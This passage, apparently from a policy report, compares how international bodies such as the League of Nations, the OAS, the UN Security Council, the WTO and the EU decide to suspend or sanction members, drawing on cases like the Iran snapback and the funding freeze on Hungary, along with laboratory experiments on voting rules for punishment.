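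| United Nations | Nine of 15 in the Security Council with no veto, then two thirds of the General Assembly | Yes | 15, then up to 193 | Never |

The African figure is approximate because some countries had two coups in quick succession, and lists differ on whether to count these as one or two.

### The League of Nations and the Soviet Union

The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations (UN), expelled the Soviet Union on 14 December 1939, two weeks after Soviet troops invaded Finland. Under Article 16 of the League's founding Covenant, its Council could expel a state that had broken the Covenant if all the other members represented on the Council agreed.

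Only seven governments voted for expulsion, according to Time's *THE LEAGUE*: France, Britain, Bolivia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, South Africa and Egypt. Greece, Yugoslavia, China and Finland abstained. The magazine reports that Greece and Yugoslavia felt uncomfortably close to the Soviet Union, China depended on Soviet supplies in its war against Japan, and Finland did not want to be both plaintiff and judge. The Soviet government's reply, Moscow News' *Appraisal by Authoritative Soviet Circles Of Dec. 14 Resolution* (1939), puts the size of the Council at 15. On that count, four members were absent, including the Soviet Union, and half of the 14 members other than the Soviet Union voted in favour.

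The Christian Science Monitor's *RUSSIA EXPELLED BY LEAGUE VOTE* (1939) nevertheless called the vote unanimous, as League officials did, because nobody had voted against it. *Was the Soviet Union Expelled From the League of Nations?* (Gross, 1945) cites several lawyers who had read the Covenant more strictly before the war. They believed that every other Council member had to be present and vote in favour, so one abstention or absence would have kept the Soviet Union in the League. Before the vote, the Council's president read the clause aloud and told the members that it provided for a vote by the governments represented on the Council. He treated the votes of those who had come and voted as enough, and nobody stopped him.

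The League's secretary-general, Joseph Avenol, had worked for this result. He told the American consul general in Geneva that Finland would not have appealed to the League without his encouragement (*The Consul General at Geneva (Tittmann) to the Secretary of State*). Avenol knew that the Council could expel the Soviet Union on its own, but he wanted the Assembly, where every member had a seat, to condemn the invasion first because its approval would carry more weight. The Assembly's president then asked everyone in favour of the condemnation to remain seated. To object, a delegate would have had to stand and be seen siding with the Soviet Union, and none did. The Irish delegate, Francis Cremins, wrote to Dublin the next day that the procedure had been "cleverly managed" and that the organisers had waived the ordinary rules where they thought it desirable (*Extracts from a report from Francis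 T. Cremins to Joseph P. Walshe*, 1939).

Soviet officials complained most about the Council's new members. Just before the vote, the Assembly re-elected Bolivia and gave seats to South Africa and Egypt, and all three voted for expulsion. Without them there would have been four votes in favour. But in the same session the Assembly also chose Finland, according to *1939* (2013), a reprinted yearbook article, and China, according to Papers Past's *Assembly Urges Aid For Finns*, and both abstained. Because expulsion depended on the absence of objections, not the number of supporters, the new members helped only if the governments they replaced would have voted against. One of these was New Zealand, which is unlikely to have defended the Soviet invasion. The extra votes mainly made the majority look larger.

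The abstentions mattered much more, because they let Greece, Yugoslavia and China avoid offending the Soviet Union without protecting it, and let Finland decline to judge its own case without blocking the expulsion. The Soviet Union had no ally on the Council willing to vote against expulsion. The same clause was in force when Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, but the League did not expel Italy, so the voting rule alone cannot explain why the Soviet Union was the only state the League ever expelled.

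### Mercosur and the OSCE

Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, can suspend a member with the agreement of very few governments. Its Ushuaia Protocol of 1998 applies when a country's democratic order has broken down, and the other members decide by consensus without the accused country. On 22 June 2012 Paraguay's Senate removed President Fernando Lugo after a trial that lasted about a day. Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay suspended Paraguay a week later. They used its absence to admit Venezuela, which the Paraguayan Senate had been blocking, so they had something to gain from the suspension besides defending democracy.

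In August 2017, Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay suspended Venezuela from Mercosur. Within the previous week, President Nicolás Maduro's government had held an election for a new assembly with powers that overrode those of the opposition-controlled parliament. Governments friendly to Maduro had by then lost power in Argentina and Brazil. In a group this small, one or two changes of government can leave the accused without an ally. Fewer governments also have to agree. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, three will all agree 73 per cent of the time, and 26 only 6.5 per cent of the time.

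Yet in July 1992 a much larger group of 51 governments reached a consensus to suspend Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia. They were the other members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), then still called a conference. That January it had adopted "consensus minus one", which allows political steps against a state without its consent if it has clearly and grossly violated its commitments and has not corrected this. The governments were reacting to the same war, and the UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on Yugoslavia in May. Russia, the most likely objector, went along. If the governments had decided independently, each with a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, they would have reached a consensus about once in 200 attempts.

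The OSCE has not suspended Russia for invading Ukraine in 2022. "Consensus minus one" excludes only the accused state's vote, so a single committed partner can still block suspension. Belarus, which let Russian troops attack from its territory, could have done this for Russia, just as Poland and Hungary promised to protect each other under Article 7.

### Bodies that decide by majority

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, suspended Russia's rights of representation on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine. In its Committee of Ministers, 42 of the 47 members supported the suspension, and only Russia and Armenia voted against it. Article 7 requires all the other members to agree on a finding of breach, so under that rule Armenia's vote alone would have protected Russia. The committee expelled Russia on 16 March, a day after the Russian government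 announced it would leave.

The same two-thirds rule was in force when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but the governments on the Committee of Ministers chose not to use it to suspend Russia. Russia kept its seat on the committee, although the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, took away the Russian delegation's voting rights.

A count of suspensions can also miss cases where the threat of suspension had an effect. Greece's military government withdrew from the Council of Europe in December 1969, just before the ministers were due to vote on Greece's membership. The table therefore does not list Greece as a suspension, although the prospect of losing the vote probably hastened its exit.

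The Organization of American States (OAS) may suspend a member by a two-thirds majority when its democratic order has been interrupted and diplomacy has failed. On 28 June 2009 Honduran soldiers seized President Manuel Zelaya and flew him out of the country. The OAS suspended Honduras on 4 July by 33 votes to none. Nine years later it was much more divided over Venezuela, where democracy had broken down over several years. In June 2018 a resolution that opened the way to suspension received 19 votes, with four against and 11 abstentions. Suspension would have needed 24 votes. The OAS did not go on to vote on it, and Venezuela had already given notice that it was leaving.

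The OAS had excluded Cuba's communist government in 1962 with 14 of 21 votes, exactly two thirds. Six governments abstained, and only Cuba voted against. The exclusion of Cuba and the suspension of Honduras would also have passed under Article 7's rule for finding a breach, because no government except the accused objected. Of these votes, only the Council of Europe's vote on Russia needed a majority rule to succeed.

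The threshold could still have affected the vote. Governments that might have objected to suspending Honduras knew that objecting would not prevent it, so they had little reason to isolate themselves. If each had held a veto, one might have used it or traded it for concessions. A unanimous vote under a majority rule therefore doesn't prove that the same governments would have agreed if unanimity had been required.

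The African Union's 15-member Peace and Security Council decides on suspensions. It seeks consensus but can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority, and a member whose own situation is under discussion takes no part. The Union's founding treaty bars governments that come to power by unconstitutional means from its activities. The council has applied this rule after coups in Mauritania, Guinea, Madagascar, Mali, Egypt, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, among others, often within days.

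The African Union has not always suspended members after military takeovers. It did not suspend Chad in April 2021, when President Idriss Déby died and a military council led by his son took power and dissolved the parliament. It also did not suspend Zimbabwe in 2017, when President Robert Mugabe resigned after the army put him under house arrest. The governments on the AU's Peace and Security Council did not want to punish either takeover, though they could have done so without a unanimous vote.

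### The veto in the Security Council

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can suspend a member against which the Security Council has taken preventive or enforcement action (Article 5) and expel one that persistently violates the Charter's principles (Article 6). Both penalties require a Security Council recommendation, which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto, and then a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly. These five may vote on their own cases, so none of them can be suspended or expelled against its will, and each can also block the suspension or expulsion of any other country.

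On 30 October 1974 the Security Council voted on a proposal to expel South Africa, whose government excluded the black majority from political power. Ten of the 15 members voted in favour, one more than required, but Britain, France and the United States vetoed it. Two weeks later the General Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, ruled that the South African delegation could not take part in the Assembly's work because the Assembly had rejected its credentials. Members upheld his ruling by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions. South Africa kept its UN membership but did not return to the Assembly until 1994.

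Rejecting a member's credentials gave the Assembly a substitute for suspension that no veto could stop, but its legality was doubtful. The UN's legal counsel had advised in 1970 that members should not use credentials to deprive a state of rights that the Charter protects by a special procedure. A strict voting rule can thus lead a determined majority to work around it, much as fourteen EU governments acted against Austria outside the treaties in 2000 because the treaties offered no usable procedure.

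Russia's case in 2022 allows a closer comparison, because the same state faced two rules within the same organisation. The UN could not have suspended Russia from membership over the invasion of Ukraine, because Russia would have vetoed the recommendation. But the General Assembly can suspend a member of the Human Rights Council, a UN body with 47 seats, if two thirds of those voting agree. On 7 April 2022 it suspended Russia from the Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. The accused, the offence and most of the voters were the same, and the voting rule made a clear difference. The penalty was also smaller, though, and some of the 93 governments might have refused to remove Russia from the UN altogether, even if they could have.

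### Sudden breaches and gradual ones

Most of these bodies acted within weeks of a dramatic event. Mercosur suspended Paraguay seven days after Lugo's removal, the OAS suspended Honduras six days after the coup, and the Council of Europe suspended Russia one day after the invasion. Governments that gradually undermined courts or elections usually kept their seats, regardless of the voting rule.

The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, adopted in 2007, covers gradual breaches as well as coups. It treats a constitutional amendment that infringes the principles of democratic change of government as an unconstitutional change of government. Several presidents have since had term limits changed or removed so that they could stay in office, but the African Union has not suspended their countries for it.

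Other governments can see that a coup has happened and when, but a government that packs a constitutional court can claim to be correcting its predecessor's abuses, and its allies can point to a similar law elsewhere. Presidents also worry about being the next victim of a coup, so punishing one protects them. But they may fear, as some EU governments did, that they will be the next accused of weakening the courts. New military rulers have also had little time to make allies or trade favours, whereas Orbán had spent years working with other leaders in the European Council.

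The pattern has exceptions. South Africa's racial laws were decades old when the General Assembly shut out its delegation. Venezuela's democracy had been deteriorating for years before Mercosur suspended the country, although the new assembly in 2017 gave the other governments a specific event to react to.

The table does not show that lower thresholds cause more suspensions. Africa had many coups in these two decades and the EU had none, so the African Union had far more occasions to act. A fair comparison would divide the number of suspensions by the number of serious breaches, but there is no agreed list of serious breaches. The penalties also differ, because suspension from the African Union's meetings harms a government less than losing its vote on EU laws that bind it. Finally, bodies choose their voting rules partly according to what their members will accept, so a body with a low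 threshold may have members who were readier to punish from the start.

Eight bodies are too few to separate these causes. The votes on Russia in the Council of Europe and on South Africa in the Security Council are better evidence than the totals, because in both a large majority was willing to punish and the result depended on whether one or three objections could block it. Crimea, Chad and Zimbabwe are evidence for the other view, because governments did not act even though they didn't need unanimity.

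### Voting on punishment in the laboratory

Experiments can change the voting rule while keeping the players and penalties nearly the same. Economists and sociologists do this with a public goods game, in which each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players. The group earns the most if everybody contributes everything, but each player earns the most by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others gave. Players who do this are called free riders. When nobody can punish them, contributions usually fall round by round.

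van Miltenburg, Buskens and colleagues (2014), in *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game*, compared three rules for punishing free riders. They recruited 184 students at Utrecht University and put them in groups of four, with new groups each round. Each player had 20 points, and each point in the pot returned 0.4 points to every member of the group. After seeing what the others had given, players could vote to punish any of them. A punishment cost each player who voted for it 2 points and took 6 points from the target for each such vote. Some groups punished on the vote of a single player. Others needed two of the three players who were not the target, and the rest needed all three. If too few players agreed, nothing happened and nobody paid.

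| Rule | Votes needed among the other three | Cases with at least one vote to punish but no punishment | Estimated rise in contributions compared with no punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | None | 13.9 points |
| Majority | 2 | 58% | 10.2 points |
| Unanimity | 3 | 81% | 5.9 points |

The estimates in the last column come from a statistical model that allows for the many players who gave the minimum of zero or the maximum of 20. They are larger than the differences between the groups' actual averages, but the order is the same. Contributions were highest when one player could punish alone and lowest when all three had to agree. Even under unanimity, where players carried out the threat in only about a fifth of cases, contributions were higher than with no punishment at all.

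The condition p × C > G helps to explain this. A player who keeps all 20 points gains 12, because contributing them would have returned only 8. Under unanimity a punishment always took 18 points, since all three players had to vote for it, so a selfish player would be deterred if the chance of punishment were above two thirds. The overall rate was 19 per cent, although players who gave much less than the others attracted more votes and so probably ran a higher risk. Under the individual rule a single vote took only 6 points, but every vote took effect, so the rules differed in both the size and the likelihood of the penalty.

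In the experiment, the unanimity rule did not seem to weaken players' will to punish. They were about as likely to vote for a punishment under unanimity as under the other two rules, and the punishments failed because too few players agreed. But players lost nothing when a vote failed, and the target never learned of it, whereas an EU government that votes for a warning risks retaliation.

Stricter rules protected players from unfair punishment. A quarter of the votes to punish targeted people who had given at least as much as the average of the others. The majority rule blocked 91 per cent of these votes, and unanimity blocked 98 per cent. Moving from majority to unanimity added little protection but blocked many more punishments overall. This supports a high threshold below unanimity.

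Requiring some agreement can raise contributions when unfair punishment is common. Casari and Luini (2009), in *Cooperation under alternative punishment institutions*, ran a similar game with 240 students at the University of Siena, in groups of five. Under what they called the consensual rule, a punishment took effect only if at least two of the four other players wanted it. The name is misleading, because two of four is not even a majority. Players contributed an average of 8.46 of their 20 tokens under this rule, against 4.46 when anyone could punish alone.

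The consensual rule blocked more than seven in ten attempts to punish the most generous players, but fewer than one in ten attempts to punish those who gave nothing. By the last round, players under this rule earned 13 per cent more than in the last round without punishment, while those who could punish alone earned 20 per cent less. Most of the jump in contributions under the consensual rule came from two of its four sessions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

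The experiments in Utrecht and Siena had different results because players behaved differently when they could punish alone. In Siena, some of them punished generous players, which discouraged contributions. In Utrecht, this happened too seldom to matter. Contributions were similar in both cities when punishment required two votes. Requiring a second vote therefore helps against spiteful or partisan punishers but is a hindrance where there are few of them. Neither result supports requiring everyone's vote.

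A later experiment suggests why gradual breaches are so hard to punish collectively. In *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2017), players gave either everything or nothing, and punishing a player required the votes of one, two or three of the five others. In some groups, players saw each other's choices accurately. In the rest, each player had a 20 per cent chance of seeing another player's choice reversed. Cooperation increased with the number of votes required in the groups that saw choices accurately, and decreased with it in the others.

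Requiring more votes protects innocent players but makes it harder to punish free riders. Suppose three players in a group are willing to punish free riders. If one vote is enough, an innocent player has a 49 per cent chance of being punished because at least one of the three sees her wrongly. If three votes are needed, that chance falls to 0.8 per cent, but a real free rider has only a 51 per cent chance of being punished, since all three must see him correctly. A coup resembles the game in which everyone sees clearly. A slow takeover of the courts is closer to the game in which players make errors, except that governments can discuss what they have seen and sometimes have reasons to ignore it. The evidence is not settled, since van Miltenburg and colleagues mention an experiment by Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner in which a collective rule did better both with and without errors. The 2017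 experiment also had no unanimity rule.

The Utrecht results are statistically weaker than the table of contributions suggests. There were only four sessions for each rule, and players in a session met repeatedly, so their decisions were not independent. The most cautious analysis, which allows for this, found no significant differences between the three rules. A simple comparison of session averages found a significant difference between individual punishment and unanimity, but not between majority and unanimity.

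The players were also anonymous students who could not talk to each other and had a few euros at stake. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that communication and repeated meetings might make agreement easier, and that having to pay for a punishment before knowing whether others would join in would make it harder. Both conditions apply to governments, which also have allies who have promised in advance to vote no. The experimenters deliberately ruled out such alliances by shuffling the groups and hiding identities.

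## Rules under which the sanction takes effect unless a vote stops it

In most international bodies, an accused member keeps its rights if the others fail to agree, whether the rule requires unanimity or a two-thirds majority. Under a few procedures, the penalty instead takes effect unless the members agree to stop it. The default outcome then matters more than the voting threshold.

If a sanction under Article 7 took effect unless all 26 other governments voted to stop it, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the sanction would still take effect 93.5 per cent of the time. Under the present rule, all 26 must support a finding of breach, so if each were 90 per cent likely to support one, the finding would pass 6.5 per cent of the time. One committed ally could no longer save the accused under the reversed rule, because it would have to persuade every other government,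 including any that complained. The EU's 2011 rule on budget fines is a weaker version, since a qualified majority is enough to stop a fine.

### Trade disputes under the GATT

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which took effect in 1948, let a government complain that another was breaking its trade commitments. A panel examined the complaint, but its report had no legal force until the members adopted it. The treaty allowed majority votes, but members came to decide by consensus, and the accused government took part. It could therefore block the creation of a panel, the adoption of a ruling against it, or permission for the winner to retaliate. Retaliation means withdrawing trade benefits from the loser, for instance by raising tariffs on its goods.

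GATT members authorised retaliation against a broken commitment only once in 47 years. A GATT record shows that the Netherlands asked to cap imports of American wheat flour at 57,000 tonnes in 1953, until the United States lifted its restrictions on Dutch dairy products. The members allowed 60,000 tonnes. *G.A.T.T. Authorises Retaliation* (The Press, 1954) reports that by November 1954 the American restrictions were as severe as before and the Dutch delegate was asking to renew the permission. The Netherlands never enforced the cap, so the case reveals little about whether retaliation works.

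The GATT had one rule of this kind, which covered emergency trade barriers. A country could raise such barriers to protect its producers from a surge of imports. If talks with the affected exporting countries failed, those countries could withdraw equivalent benefits unless the GATT's members disapproved, as the Senate Finance Committee's *The GATT Provisions on Compensation and Retaliation* (1973) explains. In one such dispute, Canada agreed to remove a levy on American strawberries and offered other trade concessions, which the United States accepted. But the rule did not cover ordinary complaints about broken commitments.

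### What changed in 1995

The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the GATT's dispute procedure with new rules in 1995. It normally decides dispute matters by consensus, but it uses reverse consensus to set up a panel, adopt the panel's ruling and authorise retaliation. Each of these decisions takes effect unless every member present agrees to reject it. Because the member that benefits would have to join in the rejection, the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)* calls all three decisions automatic.

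The accused member can still delay the process. On 24 November 2026 the United States refused Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs, but if Brazil asks again, only a consensus against the panel can stop it. Retaliation is also delayed until the losing member has had time to comply. In March 2026 Indonesia asked to retaliate against the EU, which formally objected, according to the European Union's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026). Such an objection would have ended the matter under the GATT, but under WTO rules it sends the request to arbitrators, who can limit the amount of retaliation but cannot excuse the breach.

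Since 1995 WTO members have authorised retaliation in at least a dozen disputes, including by the United States against the EU over bananas and by Canada and Mexico against the United States over meat labels. Around the end of 2025 they authorised the EU to retaliate against the United States over duties on Spanish olives, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*.

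The new rule does not explain the whole increase from one to a dozen. The WTO has more members than the GATT had for most of its existence, and its rules also cover services and intellectual property. Many losing governments under the GATT accepted rulings they could have blocked, because they wanted other governments to do the same when they lost. Retaliation is still rare. Brazil's complaint was the WTO's 646th, so members have authorised retaliation in roughly 2 per cent of disputes. The foreword to *WTO Retaliation Effectiveness and Purposes* (2025) attributes this to governments complying with the vast majority of rulings. Many disputes are also settled before a ruling.

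### How the losing side regained its veto

WTO rulings and penalties take effect unless members agree by consensus to block them, but appointing judges to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panel rulings, requires ordinary consensus. The body has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. From 2017 the United States refused to agree to new judges, arguing that the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, and it could no longer hear new appeals.

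Members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore prevent adoption by appealing to a court that has no judges, which trade lawyers call an appeal "into the void". This gives the loser back much of the veto it had under the GATT. According to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), the head of the WTO's legal division has counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year. The United States made one of them in February 2026, over tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that it appealed at the same meeting where it blocked new judges for the 95th time.

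By 24 November 2026 the count had reached 102. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that 132 members sponsored the proposal to start filling the seats. The United States replied that the Appellate Body had created new rights and obligations, and cited 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Members have also discussed making panel rulings final, which would close the loophole by abolishing the appeal.

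Some WTO members now send appeals against each other to arbitrators, under a substitute arrangement set up in 2020. It covers 62 members and 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*, but the United States has not joined. Retaliation also remains possible if the losing government chooses not to appeal, which was the United States' choice in the olives dispute.

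The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases despite the paralysis. That is about eight a year since 2019, down from about 24 a year before. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the system has stopped functioning. But some governments may have stopped filing complaints because they expect the loser to appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, though the caseload could also have fallen for other reasons.

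### The Iran snapback

In 2015 the UN Security Council reversed the default for a much graver penalty, UN sanctions on Iran. Iran had agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions without Russian or Chinese consent if Iran broke the deal, so Resolution 2231 included a procedure that diplomats call "snapback".

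Any government still taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If no member submitted one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. If the Council did not adopt such a resolution, the sanctions from six earlier resolutions returned at the end of the 30th day.

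A resolution to continue relief needed nine of the 15 votes and no veto. Any of the five permanent members could therefore bring the sanctions back by voting no, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this. *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) reports that some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". It also identifies a precedent in a few UN sanctions committees, which avoid deadlock by treating some decisions as adopted unless every member rejects them. Some designs for AI agreements similarly let computing continue only while each party consents.

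The procedure did not make clear who could start it. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018 but tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that leaving the deal had not changed this. Most Council members rejected the argument, and the Council did not act on the complaint. The United States then declared the sanctions restored, but other governments carried on as before.

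Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's own dispute procedure in January 2020 but held off using snapback for more than five years. Their power to use it was due to expire on 18 October 2025. That August they offered to support an extension if Iran resumed cooperation with the UN nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 28 August they began snapback by notifying the Council.

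The Council voted on continuing the sanctions relief on 19 September. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The resolution was five votes short, so the result did not depend on a veto. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deal for six months and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

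Russia and China had objected to the procedure and to the conduct of the states using it. They blamed the United States for leaving the deal, and Russia accused the three European states of chronically violating it. A letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) argued that a complaint had to go through the deal's dispute procedure before reaching the Council. The Europeans replied that they had opened that procedure in 2020. After the second vote, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the Russian delegate said that there had been no snapback and would be none. The British delegate insisted that every state had to apply the sanctions.

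### Sanctions without monitors

The restored sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise work on ballistic missiles. Snapback also revived a committee to supervise the sanctions and a panel of experts to report violations, but the Council had to choose the experts by consensus. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that Russia and China rejected eight candidates in April 2026. The committee could not work either, because members had not agreed on a chair.

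On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate by a year. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The mandate ended before the panel had any members (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Western governments may now monitor the sanctions themselves, as they have done for North Korea since a Russian veto ended the UN panel for that country in 2024.

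Both cases share a weakness. Nobody could veto the penalty, so opponents withheld consent from the people needed to judge the breach or enforce the result.

| Decision | If members cannot agree | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| GATT ruling or retaliation | It fails | Any member, including the loser |
| WTO ruling | It takes effect | Nobody by voting, but the loser can appeal into the void |
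| WTO retaliation | It goes ahead | Nobody |
| Appointment of WTO appeal judges | The seats stay empty | Any member |
| New UN sanctions | They fail | Any permanent member |
| Return of UN sanctions under Resolution 2231 | They return | Nobody, once a participant has complained |
| Appointment of UN sanctions experts | The panel stays empty | Any Council member |

### What a reversed default leaves open

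When the default is reversed, the sanction takes legal effect and no ally of the accused can block it. In the credibility condition, p × C > G, this removes the least likely step from the calculation of p. But someone still has to start the procedure, and the three European governments waited until their power to do so was about to expire.

This rule also gives the accuser a great deal of power. At the WTO, a panel has to find a breach before anyone can retaliate. Under Resolution 2231, a participant needed only to believe that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, and no independent body had to agree. Lifting the restored sanctions takes an ordinary resolution, which the United States, Britain or France can veto. Iran therefore cannot be sure that compliance would bring relief, so it has less reason to comply.

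States can ignore a legal duty to apply sanctions. Russia and China regard the sanctions on Iran as void, and Britain has accused Russia of helping Iran evade them and of receiving Iranian-designed drones. If Iran's main partners ignore the sanctions, C may be small even when p is close to one. WTO retaliation depends less on other states, because the country that wins a dispute can raise its own tariffs without help.

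Iran's compliance has been mixed. On 9 September 2025, during the 30-day countdown, Iran signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA, so the threat may have had some effect. But by November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant and could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before snapback, and another war began in February 2026, so nobody can separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the attacks.

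In trade, the United States repealed a law that had distributed anti-dumping duties to American companies, but kept making payments under it. The Congressional Research Service's *WTO Dispute Settlement* notes that EU and Japanese sanctions continued because of these payments. The EU amended its disputed biofuel rules three weeks after objecting to Indonesia's request to retaliate, although it may have planned to amend them anyway.

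Researchers could use the appeal stoppage to test how much a reversed default improves compliance. A government that has joined the arbitration arrangement cannot appeal into the void against another participant, but it can against a non-participant. Researchers could compare how often, and how quickly, the same government withdraws an illegal measure in each situation. Studying the same government in both situations would partly correct for law-abiding countries being more likely to join. If it complied equally well in both, the binding ruling would be adding little.

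The best evidence of whether snapback affected Iran would be shipping, banking and arms records from countries that reject it. If their dealings with Iran fell after September 2025 by more than the wars can explain, the UN sanctions had some effect of their own. If dealings fell only in Western countries, which had national sanctions anyway, snapback added little economic pressure. The expert panel was supposed to collect such records, but Russia and China kept it empty.

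## Whether warnings and penalties change conduct

EU institutions put several kinds of pressure on Hungary in the same years, so researchers can compare their effects on a single government. Ministers questioned Viktor Orbán's government at Article 7 hearings from 2019, but the hearings carried no penalty. At the end of 2022 ministers froze some of Hungary's EU money, and in 2024 the Court of Justice began fining it daily. The record offers evidence on whether warnings work on their own, whether penalties work once they take effect, and whether a penalty can deter even if nobody imposes it.

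### Warnings on their own

In November 2025, after nine hearings, Commissioner McGrath told the European Parliament that "there has been no progress" on most of the concerns about Hungary, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure* (2025). Freezing EU money did produce some reforms, but the freeze and Article 7 are not fully comparable. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (2026) points out that Article 7 covers rule-of-law and human rights issues that other EU procedures do not. Some of these, such as the government's influence over the media, helped Orbán stay in power, and he would probably have resisted changing them under any kind of pressure.

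Ulrich Sedelmeier, a political scientist, compared Hungary with Romania in *Anchoring Democracy from Above?* (2014). In the summer of 2012 Romania's prime minister, Victor Ponta, tried to remove the president and weaken the constitutional court, but he gave way on most of the European Commission's demands. Hungary's Viktor Orbán conceded much less. Sedelmeier argues that the EU had leverage over Romania that it lacked over Hungary. It was still monitoring Romania's courts under the country's accession terms, and Romania wanted to join the Schengen area, where people travel without border checks. On this reading, Ponta gave way because Romania might lose something, not because the EU criticized him. But the two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot establish that this leverage explains the different outcomes.

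Larger studies of public criticism have found mixed results. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) used data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 to track what governments did after the UN, campaigners or the press accused them of human rights abuses. Many reduced some abuses but continued or even increased others. Since the worst offenders attract the most criticism, it is hard to tell how much of this behaviour the criticism caused.

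Who makes the criticism also matters. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten, in *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018), studied the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments comment on one another's human rights records. Governments criticised their allies less harshly but were more likely to accept recommendations from them. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, so the study does not show that conduct changed. If the finding carries over to the EU, a warning to Orbán would have had the most influence coming from the governments and parties that protected him.

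### The power to freeze money

Regulation 2020/2092, which the EU adopted in December 2020, lets the Council suspend or cut funding to a member state if breaches of the rule of law there harm the EU budget, or seriously risk doing so, "in a sufficiently direct way". The Commission first notifies the government, which has one to three months to reply and can offer remedies. If the remedies do not satisfy the Commission, it gives the government another month to comment on its planned measures, then sends a proposal to the Council. The Council has a month to decide, or up to three in exceptional circumstances. The procedure takes roughly five to nine months, whereas the warning stage of Article 7 has no timetable. The accused government can vote, but because the Council decides by qualified majority, it cannot block the decision alone or with one ally.

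Hungary and Poland could not stop the regulation, so in November 2020 they vetoed the EU's seven-year budget, which needed unanimity. They relented when the other leaders agreed that the Commission would not use the regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on its legality. The Court upheld it in February 2022. The Commission notified Hungary on 27 April, about three weeks after Orbán won his fourth election in a row. The budget veto had delayed the penalty by more than a year, until after the election.

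The prospect of losing money then moved the Hungarian government to act within months. In the autumn of 2022 it promised 17 measures against corruption and set up an Integrity Authority to monitor how EU funds were spent. The Commission concluded on 30 November that Hungary had not done enough. In December the Council froze €6.3 billion, which was 55 per cent of the commitments under three programmes of cohesion funding, the EU's money for poorer regions. The Brussels Times' *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress* describes a further measure that barred the Commission from making new commitments to Hungary's public interest trusts. Orbán's government had put many universities under such trusts, so their students and researchers lost access to the exchange programme Erasmus+ and the research fund Horizon Europe.

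The Commission was also withholding nearly €22 billion of cohesion money under separate rules that required no Council vote. Orbán's government did enough to get some of it released. In 2023 it gave the National Judicial Council, a body of judges, more power over how the courts were run, and it ended human interference in the allocation of cases at the Supreme Court. On 13 December the Commission released €10.2 billion, as Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) reports, but the €6.3 billion stayed frozen.

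The European Commission (2026) found that the Judicial Council was still using its new powers more than two years after the payment, and that in January 2026 it had spoken up for judges who faced undue pressure. The continued pressure suggests that the improvement was limited. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the release, arguing that Hungary had not met the conditions. The timing of the release also raised suspicion, because EU leaders were due to meet the next day and wanted Orbán not to block membership talks with Ukraine.

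### How the Council lifted the freeze

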